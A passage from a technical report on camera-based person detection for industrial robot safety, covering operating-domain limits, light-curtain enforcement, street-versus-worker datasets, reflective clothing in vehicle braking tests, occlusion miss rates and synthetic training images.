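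Christensen and colleagues tried this on vertical and horizontal versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the true domain is known. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the computed domain were also inside the true one. But the computed domain included only 59% to 63% of the true domain's test conditions for the vertical system and 46% to 66% for the horizontal one, depending on the threshold, because the records contained no data from large parts of the true domain.

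The method does better than drawing one outer boundary around all the records. When the team removed a region from the domain, the outer boundary wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method wrongly included 4%, and less than 1% once the team had entered points from the region as exclusions. An expert's list of separate ranges has the same weakness as the outer boundary, because it includes every combination of values within the ranges unless someone thinks to exclude some.

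For a robot cell, though, the records would produce some strange results. A collapsed worker would be outside the domain if nobody collapsed during the year of recording, while reaching past the guard to free a jammed part would be inside it if workers did so every day. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay in the domain and that valid conditions missing from the records are left out. Their method also takes continuous numbers, so it suits light level and walking speed much better than clothing.

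They intend it to support experts, not replace them, and its best use in a factory is probably to compare the experts' description with the one based on records. A recorded condition that the experts left out is a gap in their list. If the experts listed a condition that never occurs in the records, the developer will have to stage any data for it.

### Enforcing an exclusion

Declaring a person outside the operating domain does not make that person safer. If a developer excludes children, the stated miss rate may well improve because children no longer count in it, but a child who follows a parent through the loading door is in as much danger as before. Every exclusion therefore needs a physical or organisational measure that keeps the excluded person away or stops the machine when they arrive.

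Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a physical measure of this kind. Their walking humanoid robot moves small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. Conveyors close off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain, a row of light beams with a receiver, guards the open side. When anything breaks the beams, a safety controller commands a stop, and the robot may not move again until an operator manually resets the system. The robot also has a laser sensor that halts it in front of obstacles, but the team left this out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is.

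The light curtain enforces the rule that nobody enters while the robot works, and it doesn't need to recognise people to do so. A worker in a fire protection suit breaks the beams just as a visitor in a suit and tie does. A learned detector can't enforce such an exclusion by itself. The developer excluded children because the detector could not be trusted to find them, so it can't be trusted to stop the arm when a child comes in.

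Exclusions that concern the surroundings are easier to enforce than those that concern people. If the domain requires bright light, a simple light sensor can stop the arm when the lamps fail, regardless of who is there. The same sensor would work in a home, but a home has no guarded entrance or supervisor to keep excluded people away. The only measure left is the manual's instruction to keep children at a distance.

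Stopping may not be safe either. A robot arm bolted to the floor can lose power and stay where it is, but Ding and colleagues point out that a walking robot would fall over. It has to keep its balance while stopping, and its balancing software has no safety certificate. Established methods covered every part of their safety chain up to the stop command, but not what the robot does next. In a home, a humanoid that cuts its power whenever it leaves its domain might fall on a toddler whose presence caused the stop.

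As developers may point out, all protective devices have conditions of use, so a bounded domain is not a defect in itself. DGUV's sensor is designed for people moving at walking pace, and ISO 13855 ties the position of a light curtain to how fast people approach and how quickly the machine stops. Someone sprinting could reach the danger before either device stops the machine, yet factories rightly rely on both. This argument is a weaker defence of exclusions that depend on what people look like. Most conditions for a light curtain concern its installation, so an inspector can check them beforehand with a tape measure and a stopwatch. A detector's conditions may include the clothing and posture of people who arrive after the inspection. Conventional devices also tend to stop the machine when they fail, since dirt that blocks a beam has the same effect as a person, whereas a network given unfamiliar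 input may indicate that nobody is there.

### When the site drifts out of its domain

A site can also leave its operating domain unintentionally. For example, staff might put up a rack that blocks one camera's view of the floor, or a forklift might knock a camera a few degrees out of position. The change may be too small for anyone to connect with the safety case. The domain description can serve as a checklist after each change to the hall, provided someone is responsible for using it.

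Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that R15.08-3, the new third part of the US standard for industrial mobile robots, focuses on user companies' responsibilities for safe daily operation. A household has nobody with these duties, although its furniture probably moves more often than a factory's racks.

NVIDIA claims that safety methods built for structured environments no longer work as robots move into less structured ones, and it names homes alongside factories, warehouses and hospitals. But its remedy is to fix cameras to the building, which makes the space more structured. A warehouse can pay a technician to mount the cameras and keep them aligned. A home robot will usually have only the cameras it carries, so its view changes as it moves. Its developer therefore can't specify a fixed camera height and angle in the domain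 description, as the developer of a factory cell can.

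## Do data sets of street pedestrians carry over to industrial workers?

Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large public collection of images, then continue its training with whatever they can film in their own hall. One such collection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), whose photographs show 80 categories of object, including people. Süme, Ponomarjova and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing human–robot collaboration with thermal images and deep neural networks*, count it among the three that researchers most often use for this purpose. Other collections contain only pedestrians. CityPersons, for example, has about 5,000 images taken from a car driving through 27 cities, with 35,000 labelled people.

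A direct test would compare how many misses per person a detector trained on street images makes among pedestrians and among workers. Such tests are scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from the contents of the data sets, car tests that use a dummy in unusual clothes, and studies whose researchers filmed workers themselves.

### What the street images contain

Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* compares eight pedestrian data sets from 2010 to 2020, including CityPersons, with the conditions that drivers meet. Six of them come mainly from cameras on cars and two from the internet. Their listed sizes add up to nearly 1.6 million labelled people. Only three include rain, and none is described as including snow, fog or smoke. Three include night scenes, but without labels for whether the headlights were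 on low or high beam. Hsu worked from the publications that describe the data sets, not from the images, so the images may include a few snow scenes that the publications don't mention. Even so, the data sets have gaps in the domain they were made for, despite their size.

Production halls differ greatly from the street scenes in pedestrian data sets. A car's camera sits at about eye level and mostly records people who stand or walk upright in everyday clothes. In a hall, people crouch at machines, climb ladders, lie under conveyors to clear a jam and carry boxes as wide as themselves. They may wear helmets, visors, hoods or full suits, and the camera often hangs from the ceiling.

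Hsu also collected the limitations of pedestrian warning systems from the owner's manuals of eleven 2020 model-year cars. Four manuals list people who are not upright. Four list people carrying luggage or a large object, and another lists people pushing something. Five list clothes that resemble the background, an attribute that the company with the blue floor and blue overalls left off its list. Oversize clothing and clothing that hides the outline of the body are each listed in one manual. Manufacturers have legal reasons to list more limitations than they have observed, and Hsu did not test these. But if a factory developer read the manuals as a description of an operating domain, much ordinary factory work would be outside it.

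A detector trained on street images can miss a worker for at least three different reasons:

- **Rare appearance.** The training images contain few people in his clothing or posture.
- **Viewpoint.** The camera sees him from an angle that the training images lack.
- **Sensor effects.** Something about the light or his clothing spoils the image before the network receives it, such as glare from a reflective strip.

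One overall miss rate mixes them together, although each needs a different remedy.

### Seen from the ceiling

When a camera looks down at a standing person at an angle θ below the horizontal, the person's height in the image shrinks to roughly cos θ of what it would be at eye level. For a car's camera and a pedestrian 20 metres away, θ is a few degrees and the loss is negligible. At 45° the person appears at 71% of full height, and at 70° at 34%. Directly under the camera, only the head and shoulders are visible.

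A camera straight above sees the whole length of a person lying on the floor, but a standing person looks shorter from that angle. The posture least familiar to a street detector may therefore give the largest outline in a ceiling camera, and upright workers may be harder to detect. A developer can't assume that the postures that are difficult on the street will also be difficult in the hall. The attribute model should consider posture and camera angle together, and the test set needs images of their combinations.

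Even a change of orientation at street level can matter. In tests from 2020 that Hsu analysed, the eleven cars approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h in good conditions. The dummy either crossed the road or had its back to the car, standing still or walking away. By day, eight cars warned the driver about equally often in both cases, but three did not:

- One car gave no warning in six runs with a crossing dummy and warned in all six with the dummy facing away.
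- Another warned in all 11 crossing runs and in only one of five with the dummy facing away.
- The remaining car warned in all ten crossing runs and in four of eight with the dummy facing away.

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They don't isolate the effect of viewpoint, though, because a crossing dummy also moves differently relative to the car, and that may affect the software that predicts a collision. There were also few runs.

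The conference paper *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection* (2020) examined human detection in a workplace that people share with robots. The researchers recorded their own images of people in different clothing from two camera positions and used them to evaluate Faster R-CNN and SSD, which were then among the best detectors. This is a good design because changing clothing and camera position separately lets a tester tell which of them causes the misses. The abstract supports the choice of these factors, but it gives no miss rates from which to estimate how much each one matters.

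Agricultural researchers faced the same problem earlier. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, noted that good data sets had brought rapid progress in detecting people on streets, but that nothing of comparable size existed for farm fields. Their data set has 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without people. The people move, take unusual poses and are often partly hidden by plants. A factory developer has little use for the vegetation but could organise data in the same way. Each image has a record of conditions such as pose and distance, so a tester can measure the effect of each condition. The images without people also let a tester count false alarms properly, which isn't possible when every image contains people.

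### A dummy in reflective strips

The best-documented evidence on clothing comes from car tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, and white clothes.

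The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in just one of 53. These totals combine all outfits and lighting levels, so they don't measure the effect of reflective clothing. To show that effect, the table gives the average speed reduction of the CR-V and CX-5 for each outfit with low beams, as published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

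| Outfit | Honda with no street lighting / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda with no street lighting / 10 lux / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |

With 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84% before reaching a dummy in plain black but did not slow at all when the same dummy wore reflective strips. On an unlit road, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so the strips could not make its response worse. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda on dark roads and hindered it under the brightest lighting, while the Honda never slowed for it. "Reflective clothing" is therefore too coarse a value for an attribute model, because a jacket and strips can have opposite effects on the same car.

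Kidd and Spivey do not settle on a cause. They suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of one human figure. They also point out that real safety clothing has its strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might help the systems register a single figure.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested real safety clothing later that year. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, again at 40 km/h with a crossing adult dummy. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers of the most visible American class. Each car made five runs in each condition.

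In daylight, the safety clothing did not worsen the results. At night, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, whatever the dummy wore. The Chevrolet Malibu avoided it once in ordinary clothes and three times in safety clothes, and the Tesla Model 3 avoided it four times in ordinary clothes and five times in safety clothes. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the Honda Accord braked in three runs and avoided it in two. When the dummy wore safety clothes, the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs.

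The four cars together avoided a collision in 12 of 20 night-time runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with safety clothes. The similar totals do not show that safety clothes may remove the protection completely for one car, the Accord. The Accord had only five runs in each type of clothing, so its result could be chance. If clothing had no effect on it, all three of its responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothes runs one time in twelve. Another Honda model failed in the IIHS test, which makes chance less plausible, though the two cars may not share the same system.

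### What this means for a camera in a hall

The tests show that clothing designed to make people easier for others to see can make them harder for an automatic system to detect, and that this effect varies between products. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that people in high-visibility vests are easy to detect and leave them out of the test set. The SMIRK simulation had a similar result, with its filter rejecting the construction worker far more often than the woman in business dress.

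These car tests can't supply a miss rate for a factory. The testers measured whether a whole car slowed down, which depends on its radar (if it has one), its software for predicting collisions and its rules against needless braking, as well as on whether the camera picture contained a recognisable person. A car may therefore have detected the dummy and still not braked. In both sets of tests, the dummy also always represented an upright adult crossing the road in front of the car.

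The difference between day and night in the AAA results makes a sensor effect likely. If the only problem were that the network had rarely seen fluorescent clothes with strips, it should probably have appeared in daylight too. At night, a car's headlights shine from close to the camera, and reflective strips send light back towards its source. However, all the Accord's daytime runs were successful, so they could hide a small loss in performance.

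On this reading, the position of the lamps matters more for a factory than the clothing rule. A ceiling camera several metres from the hall's lamps should receive little of the light that the strips return. A forklift with headlamps beside its camera is much like a car. Many depth cameras also project their own infrared light from next to the lens, so strips could blind them even in a well-lit hall. A developer can check this in an afternoon with a safety vest and the actual camera, so there is no good reason to rely on car tests instead.

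Kidd and Spivey also warn that testing organisations' use of dummies built to a fixed specification may encourage manufacturers to build detectors that work mainly for such dummies. In IIHS's standard tests, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A factory developer who always stages test images with the same three colleagues in the same overalls may likewise end up with a detector that works mainly for them.

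### Which misses more data can cure

More data helps most when the network misses people because their appearance is rare in the training data. If it misses people in fire protection suits, the developer can borrow several suits and film different people working in them, but this only works for clothing the developer has thought of. Some of this filming may be unnecessary. SMIRK's network had no construction workers in its training data and still recognised the one in the test, at least in simulation.

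Images taken from the right position can also fix a viewpoint problem, but adding more street images will not. For a ceiling camera, the developer needs images from that height and angle, and probably new ones if the next customer's hall has a lower ceiling. Street data sets are closer to what a mobile robot's chest-height camera captures, so the developer may need far fewer new images for it.

Sensor effects are the hardest to fix with more training data. When a reflective strip returns so much light that part of the image turns white, that part contains no information about the person, and no training can restore it. More examples may teach the network that two bright bars above the floor usually mean a worker, provided enough of him is still visible. It seems better to change the exposure, move the lamp further from the lens or add a second kind of sensor.

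*Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers* (Karlsson, Strand and colleagues, 2022) partly quantifies these differences, but for safety equipment rather than whole people. The researchers trained a network to find hard hats, vests, gloves, safety glasses and hearing protection. In their first test, with varied angles, light and backgrounds, it found all the vests at three metres but only 18% of the glasses. They then added 521 examples of glasses, made by changing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of existing images, but the result stayed at 18%.

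Next they kept the same network and simplified the test. Two new volunteers stood still in front of a white wall, facing a camera at head height, and the network found 62% of their glasses. Some of that gain may be due to the change of volunteers, but most probably came from the narrower domain. Finally they added images of two people from the earlier tests, with altered copies, and cropped each picture to the person's body. The network then found 96% of the glasses at three metres.

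At five metres the detector found 58% of glasses, compared with 60% before, despite 78% more examples of glasses in training. Glasses at that distance cover very few pixels, so the limit was probably the image rather than the training data. Detection of hearing protection at the same distance did improve, from 16% to 54%. A developer can't tell beforehand which limit applies, so it makes sense to try a small batch of new images before paying for a large one.

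### Data sets made to check helmets

Karlsson and colleagues were building an entrance check, in which workers present themselves to a camera before a door opens. Many data sets of workers have a similar purpose, checking whether people comply with the rules on protective equipment. Such a check starts with a person who has already been found, so these data sets can be a poor source for a factory detector even though they contain many helmets and vests. Karlsson and colleagues' network has no category for people. Such a network has nothing to detect when a worker lies behind a pallet with his helmet out of sight, and the people who label the images have no reason to mark him.

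*Large, Complex, and Realistic Safety Clothing and Helmet Detection* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a more useful data set, because it does label people. The images come from surveillance cameras in two chemical plants and cover about 40 indoor and outdoor scenes. The team recorded for a week, saved one frame in ten whenever people were in view, and reduced some 40,000 images to 12,373. Six safety inspectors labelled the images, and three graduate students checked the labels. The data set has 17,010 labelled people, many in poor light or glare that the team kept on purpose. Two earlier public helmet data sets had only 1,330 and 3,241 images, mostly from the web and with simpler backgrounds.

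The chemical-plant data set has 14,813 labels for safety clothing and 780 for other clothing, so about 95% of the clothing that the inspectors could identify is regulation wear (arithmetic from the counts). Street data sets have few people in protective clothing, whereas the rare person here is the visitor or lorry driver in a jacket, who is also the least likely to know where the robot moves. A developer could combine the two kinds of data so that neither group is missing. The proportions still wouldn't give each group's exposure, because Yu and colleagues selected images to even out the scenes and categories.

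### Ten people and a thermal camera

Süme and colleagues recorded their own data instead of using street data. They placed a thermal camera ten metres from a work area with two robot arms and filmed ten people, one or two at a time, as they walked, squatted, stretched and guided an arm by hand. A thermal camera records heat, so the colour of a vest has little effect on the image. Taking one frame per second from about 51 minutes of video gave 3,083 images. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 99.4% for people and robots together, under the lenient rule that a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by half.

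That score is excellent, but the test scene was very similar to the training scene. The team split the frames at random between training and testing, so the same ten people, in the same room and from the same angle, almost certainly appear in both sets. A test frame may have been recorded within a second of a training frame. The result therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work with a new person or camera position. SMIRK's developers addressed the problem of new people by reserving separate human figures for the final test.

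Süme and colleagues report 87.0% to 88.1% accuracy for people across one family of detectors. They judge this insufficient for safety and recommend more varied scenes. The figures appear to come from a stricter version of the score that also penalises loosely fitting boxes, so they don't mean that the detectors missed 12% of people.

The room stayed between 21.5 and 22.9°C during filming. In a foundry in summer, people would stand out less from their surroundings in a thermal image, and a suit that keeps heat out also hides the wearer's warmth from the camera. Air temperature, which has little effect on an ordinary camera, is therefore an important attribute for a thermal one. Developers who change the sensor to avoid one weakness also need to revise their list of attributes.

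### Detectors that take a written prompt

Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors learn from large numbers of images with text, and a user tells them in words what to look for. The published tests at industrial sites measure other things, so they don't yet settle whether such a detector, given the word "person", already recognizes people in every kind of workwear.

*Are Open-Vocabulary Models Ready for Detection of MEP Elements on Construction Sites* (2025) found that a small conventional detector trained on images from the site was clearly more accurate and faster than open-vocabulary models. But the objects were building services such as mechanical and electrical parts, which are surely much rarer than people in general image collections, so the gap could be smaller for people.

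Workers do appear in *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026). In a pilot with 55 videos, the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO led to the right hazard verdict in 61.8% of clips. It often failed to find the load or mistook large parts of the crane for it, so this figure is weak evidence of how many workers it missed. The team preferred another detector, YOLO-World, which found loads more reliably and processed the videos in under two minutes instead of more than fifteen.

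The researchers also trained the detector further on their few labelled images, but in these preliminary attempts it got worse at detecting people. A developer who trains a general detector further on a small batch of images of workers in hoods should therefore test it again on workers without hoods.

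## What happens when only part of a person is visible?

Factory workers are often partly hidden behind racks, machines, pallets or each other. Researchers grade this occlusion by the visible fraction, the share of a person's body or outline that is visible to the sensor. For a coverage argument, a developer can divide this fraction into bands and collect images for each, but data sets measure it in different ways, and it does not distinguish a worker whose head is visible from one whose legs are.

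### Grades that don't match

For CityPersons, annotators draw a line from the top of the head to a point midway between the feet, guessing the position of any hidden end. This line sets the height of a full-body box, which is always 0.41 times as wide as it is high. A second box encloses the visible part of the person, and its area divided by that of the full-body box gives the visible fraction. This works poorly for some factory scenes. If a post hides the middle third of a worker, the second box doesn't shrink, so the worker counts as fully visible. The full-body box is also too narrow for someone crouching, because its fixed proportions suit upright people.

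*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) lists the occlusion grades used in different data sets. The table shows some of them, along with those of *CrowdHuman* (2018), a collection of crowd scenes.

| Data set | Grades, by share of the person hidden | Grade of a person who is 60% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Partial up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | Heavy |
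| Caltech Pedestrian | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | Heavy |
| EuroCity Persons | Low up to 40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% | Moderate |
| CrowdHuman | Bare up to 30%, partial 30–70%, heavy above 70% | Partial |
| KITTI | Words only, such as "partially occluded" | Depends on the annotator |

Researchers disagree on the grades even within one data set. For CityPersons, *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) ends the heavy grade at 80% hidden instead of 75%. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a 2022 workshop paper by Feifel, Franke and colleagues, sets no upper limit. The same detector would probably have a higher miss rate with no limit, because the grade would then include people who are almost entirely hidden.

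### Why detectors miss partly hidden people

The most obvious reason a detector misses a partly hidden person is that the features it has learned to recognise are missing from the image. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, each labelled to show which of 17 body points were visible. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the best detector missed 8% of all pedestrians, and its miss rate was about 9 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For one of the weaker detectors, the difference was about 32 points for the left ankle and only 4 for the left eye.

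This doesn't prove that ankles matter more than faces. The labels count an eye as hidden even when the person is only facing away, and an object that hides an ankle often hides much of the leg too. The result is still relevant to factories, where benches and conveyors hide people's legs. The difficult case is also common on streets, where an analysis of the Caltech images found that obstacles tend to hide the lower body.

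Detection gets worse as more of a person's body is hidden, whether or not the head is visible. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* when they tested three detectors separately on 568 people whose heads were visible and 252 whose heads were hidden.

Detectors can also miss people who stand close together. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each person and then delete any box that overlaps strongly with a higher-scoring one. If one worker stands in front of another, this step can delete the box of the worker behind. The network's internal responses to neighbouring people can also merge. In *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which presents a detector for crowds, the comparison detector tended to respond to neighbouring people as one diffuse blob. *WiderPerson* (2019) describes people hidden by other people as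 a harder problem than people hidden by objects.

Detecting one of the two workers isn't always enough to stop the arm. Suppose the worker nearer the camera is outside the arm's zone and the one behind him is inside it. If the detector detects only the nearer worker, the arm keeps moving.

Training labels are a third cause. *Coupled Network for Robust Pedestrian Detection with Gated Multi-Layer Feature Extraction* (2019) is one of the studies that trained a detector on the "reasonable" part of CityPersons, people who are at least 65% visible. About 30% of the 19,654 people in the CityPersons training images are heavily hidden, according to *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd*. A developer who adopts this common selection therefore gives the network no labelled examples of the people who are hardest to detect. If the test labels also exclude these people, missing them doesn't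 count as an error.

### Miss rates as people disappear from view

The workshop paper by Feifel, Franke and colleagues lists published results for six CityPersons detectors from 2018 to 2020. The figures are log-average miss rates for people at least 50 pixels tall:

- 5.8% to 7.3% for people who were at least 90% visible
- 8.3% to 13.4% for people who were 65% to 90% visible
- 46.6% to 53.3% for people who were less than 65% visible

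The last group is too broad to show where detection starts to fail. The second study by Gilroy and colleagues addressed this by dividing 820 people into ten bands, from fully visible to 99% hidden, and testing seven detectors trained on COCO. The number of people found generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, though RetinaNet's decline began at 30%.

Two detectors from the SSD family still found most people who were 60% hidden, but they produced around 100 times as many false alarms as some of the other detectors. In one image, SSD produced 84 detections. Only one was a real person, and its score was about 0.2. A score threshold of 0.5 would discard that detection, so the SSD detectors' advantage in finding partly hidden people may disappear in a working system.

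These bands are useful for comparing detectors but too small to support a safety claim. The smallest has 55 people. Even if a detector found all of them, its true miss rate for such people could be as high as 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming a random sample).

Recent detectors still have the same weakness. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, the largest version of a widely used detector, on KITTI. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of those labelled as largely hidden. The second figure is lower than the older CityPersons results, but this isn't evidence of progress because the images, occlusion grades and methods of counting misses all differ.

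Onyenweaku and colleagues also tried to improve detection by covering parts of people in the training images. This helped with the hard cases in KITTI but not in CityPersons. They covered parts only where more than half of the person remained visible, so the method added no examples of people who were mostly hidden. Adding estimated distances to the camera image made detection worse.

### Four methods in a robot cell

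Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, compared four neural networks for locating a worker near a robot arm, using colour and depth data from a single camera. One network drew a box around the whole person, another traced the outline, a third located the joints and a fourth marked the area of each body part. A motion-capture system measured the true positions of markers on a test subject who stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted a box.

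| Method | Highest share of failed identifications | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 7% (walking 5.5 m away; lifting a box) | 370 ms | 592 mm |
| Outline of the person | 0% | 559 ms | 894 mm |
| Joints | 31% (right upper arm, while standing or sitting) | 305 ms | 488 mm |
| Areas of body parts | 41% (left lower arm, while sitting with arms stretched out) | 812 ms | 1,299 mm |

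A failure means losing the whole person in the first two rows but only one body part in the last two, so the percentages are not comparable between the two pairs. Within the first pair, tracing the person's outline was more reliable than drawing a bounding box, and the difference was greatest when the subject lifted a box or walked 5.5 metres away. Detecting workers who were carrying boxes was similarly difficult in the Fraunhofer robot cell.

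The worst result was for the arms when the subject sat and stretched them out, a posture much like reaching into a machine. The body-part method failed to identify the left lower arm in 41% of measurements, and when it did find the arm, the reported position was off by an average of 0.94 metres in one direction. The joint method failed to identify it in only 5% of measurements, but the position was off by 1.74 metres. A developer who counts only failed identifications would prefer the joint method here, even though it could report the arm on the far side of the robot.

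Bricher and Müller acknowledge that testing only one person on one task limits what their results show. The networks also date from 2014 to 2018, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The test is still unusually informative because it measured the position of body parts and the delay, which both affect whether the arm slows in time.

### Which 40% is visible?

The first study by Gilroy and colleagues measures the visible fraction more precisely. It adapts a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns, in which each body part makes up a fixed share of the body's surface. The head counts for 9%, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, each half of an arm for 4.5% and each half of a leg for 9%. Software finds the visible joints and adds up the shares of the parts they belong to. On 200 test images, this method matched the share of hidden pixels more closely than the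 CityPersons method did.

"40% visible" is also a poor attribute because it can describe workers who look completely different. By these shares, a worker is 40.5% visible if the camera sees only his head, upper torso, both upper arms and one forearm, or if it sees only both legs and one forearm. A detector may find one of these workers every time and miss the other. A developer with a hundred images of the first has filled the "40% visible" cell without testing the second.

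A forearm makes up only 4.5% of the body. If a worker stands behind a machine and reaches around it into the robot arm's path, he is about 95% hidden, and the Caltech annotators would have labelled him as fully hidden. He is still in as much danger as a worker in full view, because the robot could crush his forearm.

A better attribute model would list which body parts are visible and what hides the others, such as an object, another person, the worker's own body or the edge of the image. It would also record whether the part nearest the hazard is visible. This creates many more combinations of attributes, but a developer can drop those that the layout of the hall makes impossible.

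### A worker walks out from behind a rack

Partial visibility also delays detection, and simple geometry gives the size of the delay. Suppose a worker walks out from behind a rack at 1.6 m/s, across the camera's view. His outline is 0.45 metres wide and the detector needs to see 40% of it, which is 0.18 metres. If *f* is the fraction needed, *w* the width of the outline and *v* the walking speed, then

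extra time = *f* × *w* / *v* = 0.4 × 0.45 / 1.6 ≈ 0.11 seconds

extra distance = *f* × *w* = 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 metres

The distance does not depend on speed, so a runner also gets 180 mm past the edge of the rack before the detector can find him, but he covers it in less time.

DGUV's separation for a conventional sensor was 1,580 mm, and adding 180 mm gives 1,760 mm. At 25 frames per second, waiting for the next frame can add another 64 mm, unless the assumed response time of 0.3 seconds already includes this wait. The 180 mm may overlap with DGUV's 200 mm allowance for the size of a detectable object, which also covers a body that is only partly inside the zone. It seems prudent to keep both allowances until a test shows that the detector reliably reacts when only 200 mm of a worker's body is visible.

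The calculation assumes that the worker keeps walking. If he leans out to take a part from a shelf, he may show 30% of his outline for ten seconds, and the detector may miss him the whole time. Real detectors don't have a sharp limit at 40% either, so the developer has to measure how the miss rate changes as a person emerges, preferably with the actual rack and camera.

### Where data stops helping

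No training set can help a detector find a worker who is completely hidden, because no part of him appears in the image. If the rack in the example stands 1.2 metres from the arm's reach, even a detector that can recognise a worker from a sliver of his body would stop the arm too late. The developer has to move the rack, slow the arm or add a sensor that covers the area behind the rack.

Software can record that a worker went behind the rack and keep the arm slow until he reappears. This only works if a camera captured him going in and the system does not mistake a colleague who comes out for him.

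A developer can find most of these blind spots from a floor plan. A simple 3D model shows which parts of the body each camera would see at each place where someone could stand or crouch. Where no camera would see enough of the body, the problem is sensor placement, and more images will not solve it. Images of partly visible people are useful for the remaining places, and the 3D model also shows which body parts those images should include.

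Using several cameras is probably the best remedy for fixed obstacles. A rack that hides a worker from one camera may leave him in full view of another, so misses caused by occlusion are less correlated between cameras than between successive frames from one camera. If each of three cameras missed a worker 27% of the time, independently of the others, all three would miss him about 2% of the time. In a narrow aisle, however, racks may block two of the three cameras, which would return the miss rate to 27%. Bricher and Müller list checks with several cameras as future work.

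The results from the robot cell don't yet support relying on body-part models to detect a reaching hand, although such models seem the natural solution. They may also create a new risk. Bricher and Müller allowed the robot to move at 200 mm per second near a thigh but only 50 near the head. If an engine block hides a worker's head and leaves only his thighs visible, the controller could select the faster speed. The method's delay also increases the separation. Replacing the 480 mm walked in DGUV's calculation with the 1,299 mm for this method adds 819 mm, over four times as much as the rack did.

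Such models may be more useful for explaining a detector's decisions. Feifel's *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a detector that organises its internal features by body part, so a developer can see which parts led to a detection. The developer could then find out, for instance, that a detector depends on legs before someone installs it above a row of workbenches that hide them.

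Onyenweaku and colleagues propose a less demanding aid that estimates whether a detected person is partly hidden. It compares the distance implied by the height of the person's bounding box with the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. For one hidden pedestrian, these distances were 20.8 and 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface was part of the obstacle. The method ranked a heavily hidden person as more hidden than a fully visible one about 91% of the time. A robot could slow down when the method indicates that someone is partly hidden, but the method works only for people the detector has already found.

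Limiting the operating domain is the simplest remedy in a factory. The employer can ban tall storage within 1.8 metres of the arm's reach. For hands that reach around a machine, a fence or light curtain is still better.

The developer of a home robot cannot expect families to arrange their furniture to give the robot a clear view. A child may crawl out from under a table or stand behind a sofa, and the robot's own arm may block its camera. The developer can still have the robot treat any space it cannot see as occupied and slow its arm near that space.

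## Can synthetic people and simulated scenes fill the gaps?

A developer who has no images of a worker in a fire protection suit kneeling half behind a rack in dim light can film a volunteer in that pose and setting. Doing this for every cell, with enough different people, could take months. A computer can instead generate synthetic images for the same cells, which requires only computing time.

Developers use synthetic images to train a detector on cases missing from its real data, and to test whether it finds people in those cases. Testing needs a much stronger justification than training.

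### Rendered people and generated people

Rendering starts from 3D models. Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, describe how a developer writes the scene as a program that sets values for the shapes, materials, lights and camera, then computes the image. The developer can render a crouching worker in dim light and then change only his suit. Because the program places every limb, it can label exactly which pixels show the worker and record the position of his hidden legs, which a human annotator would have to guess. However, somebody has to model every suit and rack, and the result only approximates the texture, contrast and noise of a particular camera's images.

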